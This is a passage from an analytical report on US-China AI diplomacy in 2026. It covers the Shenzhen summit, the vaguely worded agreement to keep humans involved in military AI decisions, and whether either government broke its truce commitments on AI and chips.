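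Whether the governments missed their deadline therefore depends on what counts as an "exchange". Both could claim that the presidents' conversation was one, especially since Bessent had presented the Shenzhen meeting as a step in the dialogue. If the word means a working session where specialists compare how they test models, there is no evidence that one took place. It may have happened without publicity, but governments that want to show progress usually announce such meetings, as China did in September.

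### What Trump and Xi said in November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. She replied that countries should not form "closed and exclusive" groups on AI and that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). She did not threaten to cancel or delay it.

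In Shenzhen, the presidents repeated their September positions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump opposed regulation because he said it could hamper innovation.

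Trump and Xi disagreed less than the headlines suggest. Trump rejected worldwide rules, while Xi asked for cooperation between the two governments, which Trump had already accepted. Xi's call for human control also commits China to nothing specific. It sets no limit on how capable a model may become and no rules for who may inspect it or when a government should stop its release.

The one new result concerned the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

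Bessent's own description leaves its scope uncertain. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a single drone choosing a target. He then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation", which would not cover that choice. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a strike plan in a few seconds or one who spends a day checking it. Neither country could verify from outside how carefully the other's officers were reviewing such plans.

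### How the calm and the restrictions continued together

The Shenzhen meeting shows how far the two governments had separated diplomacy from technology policy. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The American rule on overseas computing power took effect on 19 November, the same day the two men talked for an hour.

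The two sides kept the meetings friendly partly by avoiding the hardest subjects. Greer said chip controls did not come up in May. In November, Bessent said the talks had not touched on the spying allegations surrounding Huang's sudden resignation from Nvidia, which had caused a scandal that month. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might start with something easy to show results and build trust. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers".

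Bessent led the American side of the AI talks and promoted the incident channel, while his department drafted the ban on investment in Chinese AI and, according to the Commerce Department, helped write the computing rule. He saw no contradiction. He said agreeing that a human must approve major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Having one official responsible for both the talks and the restrictions may have helped, because he knew which restrictions were coming and could judge whether the talks would survive them. But it also gave Chinese negotiators reason to wonder whether American officials would use anything they said about their models' weaknesses to write the next rule.

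China took a similar approach, praising the dialogue while proposing its own export controls on AI in October. Each government could keep both the truce and its own restrictions as long as the other tolerated those restrictions.

Nobody has tested the limits of that tolerance. Washington had not put DeepSeek on the Entity List when Reuters reported on the delay in June, and by late November Beijing had answered the American measures mainly with statements. If China cut off rare earth exports over a chip rule, or if Washington listed 100 companies at once, the same meetings might not contain the dispute.

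### Did either side break a promise?

Neither government clearly broke a specific commitment on AI, mainly because they had made so few. The truce terms the White House published in 2025 do not mention distillation, rented computing power or investment in AI companies. Washington could add companies to the Entity List or restrict data centres without breaching those terms, and China's order on Manus did not breach them either.

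China accuses Washington of breaking its word by proposing the investment ban. Its case is stronger if the leaders made a broader promise. Triolo describes the Busan agreement as a pledge by each side not to take steps the other saw as a major escalation, with American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls as the main examples. The computing rule would be hard to defend under such a pledge because Beijing objected to it strongly before it took effect.

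But the published American terms contain no such general pledge, and Triolo thought the presidents had failed to reaffirm it in May. A promise to avoid whatever the other side considers an escalation would give each government a veto over the other's security policy, which neither would knowingly accept. The investment ban was only a draft in November, so it could not yet have broken any pledge. Beijing could more convincingly complain that Washington acted against the spirit of the talks, and Washington could say the same of Beijing if Beijing knew about the copying and did nothing.

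China had met its first target under the truce, buying 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025, according to Huld. No one can judge the larger yearly purchases until the year ends. The November dialogue is the only AI commitment with a date, and the governments worded it so loosely that each can say it kept the commitment.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still had to settle the tariff cuts promised in May and decide what would happen to the truce after 10 January.
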